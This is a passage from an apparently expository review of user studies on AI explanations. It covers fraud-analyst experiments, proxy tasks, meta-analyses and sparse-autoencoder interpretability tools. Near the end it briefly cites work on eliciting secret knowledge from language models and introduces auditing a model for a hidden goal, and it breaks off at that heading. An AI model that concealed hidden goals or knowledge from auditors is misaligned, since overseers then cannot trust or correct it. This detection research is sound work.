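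Accuracy fell from 62.0% with data only to 51.0% with the score, a significant drop (p = 0.08) by the 0.10 threshold that Jesus and colleagues used. With explanations, accuracy returned most of the way to the data-only level, but the gains over the score alone were not significant, and neither were the differences from data only. The evidence on speed was stronger. Analysts took about 60 seconds per payment with data only and between 43 and 50 seconds in the other groups.

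Even the fall in accuracy is smaller than it looks. The error rates imply that 46% of the payments in the data-only group were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score group. Analysts approved most payments, so they were bound to do worse on the group with more fraud. If half the payments in each group had been fraudulent, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 60.1% in the data-only group and 52.7% in the score group.

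The last column applies the same error rates to a sample with 15% fraud, the real rate among the payments that analysts review. The data-only condition falls from first place to fourth, behind all three explanations, although the analysts' decisions haven't changed. Accuracy now depends mostly on how often analysts approve legitimate payments, and they did this more often with explanations.

### Measuring the money lost

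Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought the test closer to the analysts' daily work. They kept the real 15% fraud rate, used 500 payments per group and let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing features chosen at random and the other irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

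They replaced accuracy with a measure called Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. If $v$ is the value of a payment, then

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v+\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}\alpha\,v}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v}.$$

The researchers estimated the four constants from past transactions and conversations with the analysts. A customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one ($\lambda=3$), so approving a legitimate payment is worth $4v$. If the analyst wrongly declines a payment, the customer has a 50% chance of not completing the purchase another way ($\beta=0.5$) and a 10% chance of never coming back ($\delta=0.1$), so the mistake costs $0.5+0.1\times3=0.8$ times the payment. A missed fraud costs three times the payment, because the retailer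 loses the goods, refunds the card's owner, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

The paper gives this last constant as $\alpha=-3$, but it must be $+3$ because the formula adds it as a cost. With a minus sign, every missed fraud would count as a gain. The published results confirm this: the paper reports a regret of 8.9% for analysts who saw the score, and if all payments had the same value, their error rates would produce a regret of 9.1% with $+3$ and −4.3% with $-3$.

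An invented example with four payments shows how the measure can give a different result from accuracy. Analyst 1 approves all four, while Analyst 2 stops the fraud but also turns away two good customers.

| Payment | Analyst 1 | Loss | Analyst 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Declines | $40 |
| $100, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Declines | $80 |
| $250, legitimate | Approves | $0 | Approves | $0 |
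| $200, fraudulent | Approves | $600 | Declines | $0 |
| **Accuracy and total loss** | **75%** | **$600** | **50%** | **$120** |

The three legitimate payments add up to $400, so the possible revenue is $1,600. Analyst 1 has a regret of 600/1,600, or 37.5%. Analyst 2 is less accurate but has a regret of only 7.5%, losing a fifth as much money.

The two measures also lead to different decisions. To maximise accuracy, an analyst who can't escalate should decline a payment only if the chance of fraud, $p$, is above 50%. To minimise regret, the analyst should decline it whenever $p$ is above about 21%, the point at which $3p = 0.8(1-p)$.

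### The same analysts with the real mix

| What analysts saw besides the data | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
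| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in regret between any of the groups, and this held when they varied the constants over a wide range. The LIME group had the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Accuracy was a poor measure here because someone who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any group.

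The explanations did slow the analysts down. Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, and both differences were significant. Decisions with the score alone were 28 seconds faster than with data only. But these times include ten minutes added for each escalated payment, and analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it. The drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

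Analysts' confidence did not rise and fall with their performance. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations and rated the quality of the placebos' information very low, so they could tell the difference. Yet they lost no more money with the placebos. The placebos look more harmful when measured by fraud caught, which was lowest with irrelevant details.

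The paper calls these results drastically different from those of 2021, and says the earlier study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score was not significant. Neither study found convincing evidence that explanations lead to better decisions than the score alone. The studies differ mainly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by 5.6 points in the second (p = 0.03).

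### Three analysts in a fixed order

The three analysts were the retailer's entire available team, so the researchers randomised the payments rather than assigning different people to different groups. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts gave the same results for speed, but it can't show how a fourth analyst would respond. In interviews, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, which made them faster. Another read every explanation carefully and double-checked it.

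All three analysts also saw the conditions in the same order, starting with data only, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Any effect of an explanation is therefore mixed with the effects of practice and fatigue. In the version published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful information by the time they reached the placebos. This could explain why they were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features. It could also hide a real advantage of TreeSHAP over the placebos.

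The study also does not rule out a moderate financial effect. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments include only about 75 frauds, and a few expensive ones can change the result. Martin and colleagues, who compared these analysts with simulated users, calculated 90% confidence intervals for regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. LIME may have made no difference or cost the retailer several per cent of its possible revenue.

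### How rarity changes people's decisions

Changing the share of fraud also changes people's behavior, because they search differently for something they expect to be rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

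A study can use a realistic test set and still distort people's decisions through its practice questions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users of a medical labelling app sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. For everyone, 20% of the test images showed cancer. The researchers mixed in practice images, which came with feedback on the right answer, and varied only the share of these that showed cancer. When that share was half instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers in the test images but raised more false alarms.

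The radiologists found more when cancer was common, but the fraud analysts showed the opposite pattern. With the score, they caught 25% of the fraud in the first study, where half the payments were fraudulent, and 49% in the second, where only 15% were. They declined 22% of payments with the score in the first study and 17% in the second, a small change given that fraud was more than three times as common in the first. Perhaps they kept the habits of their real job, where most of the payments they review are legitimate. But in the second study they also had more experience with the score and could pass the hardest cases to someone else. Because these conditions changed along with the fraud rate, we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the fraud rate.

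### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

Both fraud studies at least asked analysts to find fraud. Many researchers instead use forward simulation as a proxy task. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this gives the same results as the real decision. They showed online workers 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, participants were given the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, they saw the AI's prediction and decided for themselves whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients.

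Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds. An example-based explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and an ingredient list named the main foods it had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding about the meal (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference |
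| Correct when the AI made a mistake | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |
| Explanation most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Lists (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Lists (65%) |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the examples. In the real decision, people preferred the lists but recognised the AI's mistakes more often with the examples (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

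Two other groups made the meal decision without explanations. People were right 46% of the time with no AI and 68% with only its prediction, compared with 74% when they also had an explanation. The proxy task could not have measured the gain from adding explanations, because it had no group without them.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can accept the AI's prediction without doing so. Participants in the proxy task found the lists more demanding. People who were free to skip that effort may have relied on the AI instead, and may even have taken a more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

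An additional experiment fits this account. Eleven people made the real decision in person while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each choice probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Most were graduate students, though, so they may also have differed from the online workers in other ways.

A proxy task can still be useful even if another has failed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that forward simulation may not predict how well people and AI perform together, but defends it as a minimum requirement. It argues that an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve real decisions. This is reasonable when people need to learn a general rule about the model, but less convincing when they need to notice a particular mistake. In one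 of the meal questions, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its four similar plates revealed the error. A person can notice this without being able to predict the AI's answer for the next plate.

Ratings were no better a guide to performance than the proxy task. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the final survey found no significant difference between the placebos and the explanations that had raised people's scores. The fraud analysts' opinions were also inconsistent between studies. In 2021 they rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because it showed the same feature in about 90% of cases, but in the later study they were most confident with it.

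### What a test has to keep

No study can copy every part of a job, and it doesn't need to. A difference between the test and the job is a problem when it could help or harm one study group more than the others. Both fraud studies, for example, used past payments, so no customer lost a purchase, but there is little reason to think that this favoured one explanation over another.

**A test should use the cases that people decide.** Both fraud studies used only payments that the model was unsure about. A random sample of the retailer's payments would have been mostly easy cases, where the score is usually right and following it works well. Likewise, a bank whose model decides clear applications automatically should test explanations on the applications that its officers see.

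The share of each outcome matters too, but a realistic share can leave few frauds or defaults to study. Jesus and colleagues had about 150 frauds for each explanation among 300 payments, twice as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues had among 500. Researchers who need extra frauds or defaults can report missed cases and false alarms separately, then recalculate the result for the real rate. This assumes that people would miss cases and raise false alarms just as often at the real rate, which the mammogram study gives reason to doubt. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) suggests asking participants what they believe the rates are, which would at least show whether they expect the wrong mix.

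**AI accuracy.** A test needs an AI about as accurate as the real one because, as the example of agreement and recovery rates showed, the better explanation can depend on how often the AI is right. In the meal experiment, people did better with examples when the AI was wrong, but slightly better with lists when it was right (81% against 78%). On these averages, examples are better overall if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time, and lists are better if it is right more often. However, the three-point difference could be due to chance.

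Analysts who can escalate a payment don't have to guess when they are unsure, and an explanation might help them mainly by showing which cases to escalate. A test that only lets them approve or refuse payments can't detect that benefit. The costs of each option can also change from week to week. The analysts said that managers often gave them new priorities and that the required speed was different around Black Friday, so even Percent Dollar Regret with fixed constants simplifies their job.

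If officers can skip an explanation at work, they should be able to skip it in the test. Asking about the explanation after every decision can draw attention to it, as thinking aloud seems to have done. Even in the more realistic fraud study, at least some analysts checked the values in the explanations against the payment data, which they might not have taken the time to do at work. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than the real job because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

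The analysts had less chance to learn in the experiment than at work, where they received regular feedback on their performance and on particular payments they had misjudged. In the experiment, they spent a short time with each explanation and received no feedback. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest letting analysts practise with an explanation, giving them a performance review, and then measuring only their later decisions. Such a study of fraud detection might take a few months, because cardholders soon dispute payments they didn't make. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid, so a study that gave officers immediate feedback could make an explanation look more useful than it would be at the bank.

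## Do user studies show that the best explanation changes with the task?

When explanations help in one study and fail in another, the difference may be due to the task, the participants, the AI or chance. Few researchers have properly tested whether people making decisions with an AI's help do better with one explanation on one task and with a different explanation on another. Cohen and colleagues came close to doing this in 2026, using visual puzzles and law-school admission questions.

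### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The puzzles were RAVEN matrices, in which shapes change from panel to panel according to hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. In the staged study, 27 students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They then saw either a language model's written explanation or a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected the AI's answer, and scored 48.8%. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

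The larger puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups, one of which worked alone. Another experiment gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in both experiments. The table shows the groups for which both rates are known. "Probabilities" means students saw the probability the AI assigned to each option.

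| Task | What students saw besides the prediction | Correct | Agreement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Law questions | Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Law questions | Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Law questions | Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
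| Law questions | Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with an AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, so adding written explanations to the AI's prediction had no measurable benefit. The group that received written explanations also had the lowest recovery rate of the four, though the differences in recovery were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

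On the law questions, students who saw the language model's explanations were far more accurate than any other group (p < 0.001), and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they still missed over half of its errors. The result for correcting errors is less certain than the one for accuracy, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying mistake.

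Cohen and colleagues did not test the interaction between explanation and task, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Written explanations averaged 3.5 points below probabilities on the puzzles and 25.5 points above them on the law questions, a swing of 29 points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, groups of 20 would almost never produce a swing that large by chance, but they could easily produce the 3.5-point deficit. This is good evidence that written explanations helped more, relative to probabilities, on the law questions than on the puzzles. There is no good evidence that any alternative was better on the puzzles, so the experiments do not show that using written explanations for both tasks would have hurt performance.

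Students' opinions did change with the task. They rated the probabilities clearest on the puzzles (4.42 out of 5, against 3.50 for the written explanations) and the language model's explanations clearest on the law questions (4.40, against 3.74 for probabilities).

Cohen and colleagues recalculated the probability group's results as if the system had applied a simple rule, imposing the AI's answer whenever its top-rated option led the next by more than ten percentage points and keeping the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, the highest score on the puzzles. Nobody worked under this rule, but the result suggests that the puzzle solvers lacked a good way to tell when to follow the AI.

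### What else changed between the two experiments

For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, and a small network trained on this kind of puzzle supplied the heatmaps and probabilities. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its instructions. For the law questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, explanations and probabilities.

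The explanations also covered different things. For the puzzles, the researchers asked for three or four lines on the logic behind the best choice. For the law questions, they asked for a sentence or two about each of the four options. A student who reads about every option, rather than only the case for the AI's choice, can notice that a rejected option sounds better. This difference alone might account for much of the gap in recovery.

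Recovering from a wrong answer was harder on the puzzles in any case. A student who rejects a wrong answer and then guesses has a one in seven chance of being right on a puzzle with eight options, compared with one in three when there are four.

The probabilities differed in quality too. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, so students could see that it was unsure. On the law questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Probabilities may have done badly there because they were misleading, and a better-calibrated AI could then change the result.

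Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Results can differ even for the same kind of question. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain from explanations on law-school questions, and the expert explanations in the 2026 experiment came from that study.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested the same types of explanation on two tasks. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

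Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how important each feature was to the model, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, the most similar past cases, or a counterfactual explanation. Wang and Yin then checked whether each type helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree.

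The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, and on the forest task many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to judge an AI's reasons. Someone who has never thought about forests can't tell whether it makes sense for the model to give weight to the slope of the land. But the tasks also used different data and models, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference. Even if an explanation works on one task and fails on another, that doesn't show that a different explanation is best for each task.

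Later studies have had mixed results. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a 2022 follow-up by Wang and Yin found that feature contributions served more of the three aims than other explanations did when people had some knowledge of the subject. Cau and Spano's own experiment used loan applications, which their 288 participants had little experience with. Participants completed eight practice cases with feedback, then decided on eight applications. They worked alone, with a prediction, or with a prediction and one of four explanations.

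No explanation improved accuracy significantly at the strict threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano set. Counterfactual explanations came closest (p = 0.015), followed by feature attributions (p = 0.035). Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the feature attributions, so a bank that chose by asking its staff might have rejected counterfactuals even though they did at least as well. In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals raised accuracy, but by less when the AI was right. If later studies confirm this, counterfactuals would be most useful for catching the AI's mistakes.

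Explanations don't always help people who know the subject, either. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with security knowledge had to decide whether to block internet domains as malicious. Explanations did not improve their performance, even though participants who saw them reported lower trust in the AI, which could have helped them reject bad advice. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria and doubted the AI once they saw where it drew the line between safe and malicious.

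### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

Some explanations do help professionals. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. In each, a random half of the participants saw an AI score, and the other half saw the same score with a heatmap. In one experiment, factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

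In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of faultless products or clear X-rays that they correctly passed.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
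| Agreement rate | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Recovery rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were significant, and neither group took longer with the heatmaps. The heatmaps helped the two groups in different ways. Both accepted more correct predictions, but factory workers also overruled more wrong ones, while radiologists overruled fewer, though that drop may be due to chance. Radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without. Their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. The averages imply that they correctly passed about 77% of the clear X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without.

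Part of the reason may be that the factory workers could check the highlighted spot more easily than the radiologists could. Each worker had a picture of a faultless product, so if the heatmap highlighted a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare that corner with the picture to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not vary how easy the spot was to check, so this explanation remains a guess.

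These experiments compared a heatmap only with no heatmap, so they can't show whether another explanation would have done better. They also didn't include a placebo. They do show that one type of explanation can affect recovery differently in two tasks, even though both involve experts looking for something small in an image.

In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, by contrast, heatmaps brought no significant gain over the prediction alone. A heatmap can point to a missing component because it is in one place, but highlighting the areas that influenced the AI doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, which runs across several panels.

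### When the type of explanation makes no difference

In a study of fact-checking, the type of explanation mattered much less than the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict of true or false on each claim, with its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

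One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage repeated in words. They used the AI's verdict 57.8%, 51.8% and 54.2% of the time, respectively, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.16). All three groups used correct verdicts much more often than wrong ones (73.4% versus 35.7% overall), and the type of explanation didn't significantly change this gap.

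The explanations did affect how people worked. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Some people apparently used the explanation as a summary and skipped the originals, but this did not make them noticeably worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge an AI's output. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Differences between the explanations might have appeared if participants had been unable to check them.

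The pilot sessions for this study also show how a small change to a fact-checking task can affect what people use. Warren and colleagues first asked whether each claim was true, and people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. When the researchers instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict and added a five-minute limit, people paid more attention to the AI, and the explanation had a larger role.

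In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust an AI's settings for a simulated egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. The explanations indicated which settings to leave alone and which to change. One group received them as a bar chart, another as rules and the third as ordinary sentences.

Participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without an explanation and 54% with one. Neither success (p = 0.47) nor the number of attempts people needed differed significantly between the three formats. The overall gain probably overstates the effect of explanations, because everyone cooked three eggs without them before cooking three with them, and so had more practice the second time. Practice doesn't bias the comparison between formats in this way, because each group saw only one format.

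This is evidence against the idea that designers must always find the right format. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the content must suit the decision, because all three groups received nearly the same content, which was very useful for this decision. For an ostrich egg, the written version recommended setting the ratio of yolk to white between 0.6 and 0.7, and the correct value was 0.7. People can follow such direct advice in almost any form. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights, the better format depended on the task and the model, but those two formats described a model's behaviour in different ways.

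Researchers often believe that the best explanation depends on the task, even when their own results don't show it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, suggests that no single form of explanation is sufficient across all tasks and applications, based on the different purposes and limitations of each form. The fact-checking experiment in the same doctoral thesis found no difference in reliance between the explanations it compared.

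### What an average can hide

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can estimate the average effect of explanations without showing whether the best explanation changes with the task. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants. Adding an explanation to a prediction improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is an improvement of about 1.4 percentage points.

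| Type of explanation | Average effect over the prediction alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the three types were not significant (p = 0.49). The true benefit may be smaller than the average, because the studies with the lowest risk of bias found an effect of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for those with the highest risk.

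We would expect this result if no explanation is best in general, but also if explanations make little difference to anyone. Haag tested whether one type does better on average across tasks, but not whether the better type changes from task to task. The range of tasks was also narrow. To make the studies comparable, Haag kept only those that scored decisions as right or wrong, and excluded those in which people predicted the model's output. The meta-analysis therefore leaves out many of the questions for which different explanations should be most useful, such as how a model would respond to a change in its input.

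Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether people working with an AI outperform the better of the two alone. Their analysis covered 74 studies and 370 effect sizes, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), who reanalysed the data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better one alone, and whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between studies. Outperforming the better one alone, which Fok and Weld called complementary performance, is a harder standard to meet than Haag's. The analysis also groups all explanations together, so it cannot show which type is best.

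An average close to zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, such as gains of 6 points on half of all tasks and losses of 6 points on the other half. But the results of individual studies would then vary more than expected by chance.

About half of the variation between results in Haag's data is more than sampling error would produce. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects typically differ from the average by about 0.2. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of them are negative. But when Haag removed the five most unusual results, the share of variation beyond sampling error fell to 15%, and chance could account for what remained (p = 0.15). Those five results might come from tasks where explanations matter a great deal, or from studies with unusual problems. Haag attributes them to differences in context, but did not test which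 differences were responsible.

Berger and colleagues found that results with explanations may reverse depending on whether people are told the right answer after each case. They compared studies with and without this feedback in the data that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

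A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations accompany good predictions. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the benefit itself is uncertain. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the others in many other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

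Any average could hide opposite effects on different tasks, so that possibility alone isn't evidence that they exist. Opposite effects can also appear by chance. A worthless explanation tested on two tasks has about a 50% chance of coming out ahead on one and behind on the other. With 20 people per group and a spread of 15 points, a difference of 5 points in either direction would not be unusual. Since no two tasks are alike, anyone who then looks for a difference between them to explain the result will find one. Researchers need to predict which explanation each task will favour before they run the study, and then test the interaction between task and explanation.

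### Which features of a task seem to matter

The best explanation changed with the task most clearly in the comparison of LIME and SHAP, and researchers had predicted this change from how the two methods work. The alien-medicine study also confirmed some of the differences that its simulations had predicted. In both cases, people answered questions about how a model or an explained decision rule worked. For decisions about the world, such as whether a product is defective, the evidence that the task affects how much an explanation helps is much stronger than the evidence that it affects which explanation is best.

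The best-supported reason is probably that people could check the AI's answer. The factory workers could compare a highlighted spot with a faultless product, the fact-checkers could open the documents, and the students answering law questions could compare what the AI wrote about each option with the text of the question. But the puzzle solvers could also have checked a written explanation against the shapes, and their recovery was still very low. Checking may have taken too much effort, or they may have lacked the skill to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. None of these experiments varied how easy it was to check an explanation while keeping everything else the same.

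People seem to need enough knowledge to judge the AI's reasons, as the forest task suggests, but explanations add little if they can already do the task well. Guo and colleagues found that explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, where they were close to guessing, but didn't help them judge the tone of beer reviews, which they already did well. Explanations might therefore help most when people know something about the subject but still have a lot of room to improve. This hypothesis is reasonable but has only indirect support, and Roch and colleagues' security experiment gives a reason not to assume that knowledgeable people will benefit.

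The evidence is weakest for matching the medium of the explanation, words or pictures, to that of the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, but that readers have to translate them into shapes and positions to solve a visual puzzle. Haag offers a similar account based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the presentation of information matches what the task demands. But heatmaps were no better than words on the puzzles, and a chart, rules and sentences worked about equally well in the egg experiment. Researchers could test the effect of the medium by presenting the same logical problem in words and in shapes, and pairing each version with both a written and a visual explanation of the same reasoning.

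## Does the same hold for tools that look inside language models?

LIME and SHAP work from a model's inputs and outputs, while other tools work from what happens inside it. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers build tools that turn these numbers into something a person can read. The researchers hope these tools will help answer bigger questions than whether to approve a single loan, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, what caused it to fail, or whether a company should release it.

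### What a sparse autoencoder shows

The best-known of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A single activation number usually helps to represent many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. An SAE is a small neural network that converts the list of activations $a$ into a longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, then uses $z$ to build an approximation $\hat a$ of the original. In its standard form, training minimises

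$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The first term measures the error in the approximation. The second pushes the entries of $z$ towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Researchers call each entry of $z$ a feature. It is a pattern in the model's activity, unlike the features of a loan application, which are facts about the applicant. Researchers label an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to describe those texts.

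Dozens of features can be active at each word, so someone has to choose which ones to show. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. With invented numbers, a feature with an activation of 5 that is active half the time scores 3.5, while one with an activation of 2 that is active 1% of the time scores 9.2. This scoring suits a search for something unusual, but it could leave out a common feature even when the decision depends on it.

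### Judging a tool by the decisions it changes

In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise and that serve a purpose outside interpretability research.

They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. "Remove these 200 training examples" would be concrete, while "this could inform safety research" is vague. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The advice to remove the training examples would score highly on validation only after someone had removed them and shown that the model improved.

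Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability tools only with each other. They argue that a tool for changing a model's behaviour should have to outperform simpler methods, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model a little more. They cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which the simpler methods often did better.

The paper does not require every project to lead to an action. It cites David Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research in 2025, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. One of its examples supports him. A 2021 study described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory, without recommending any action. Later researchers used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

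### Was the model trained on toxic comments?

Guo and colleagues applied their decision framework to a small audit. They trained two models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. The auditor saw a comment and the most important SAE features, and had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The comment's text doesn't show which model processed it, so the features could give even an ideal agent new information.

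| SAE features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The available information levelled off at three features, which contained about 96% of the theoretical value. Accuracy kept rising with the fourth and fifth, perhaps because they repeated the same information in a form that was easier to use. Even with five features, the auditor used only a small part of the available information. Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help.

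The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result may not apply to people, who might find five features more confusing than three. The audit also involved only two models, and the same features might not reveal that a third model had learned from toxic comments.

### Four teams and a hidden goal

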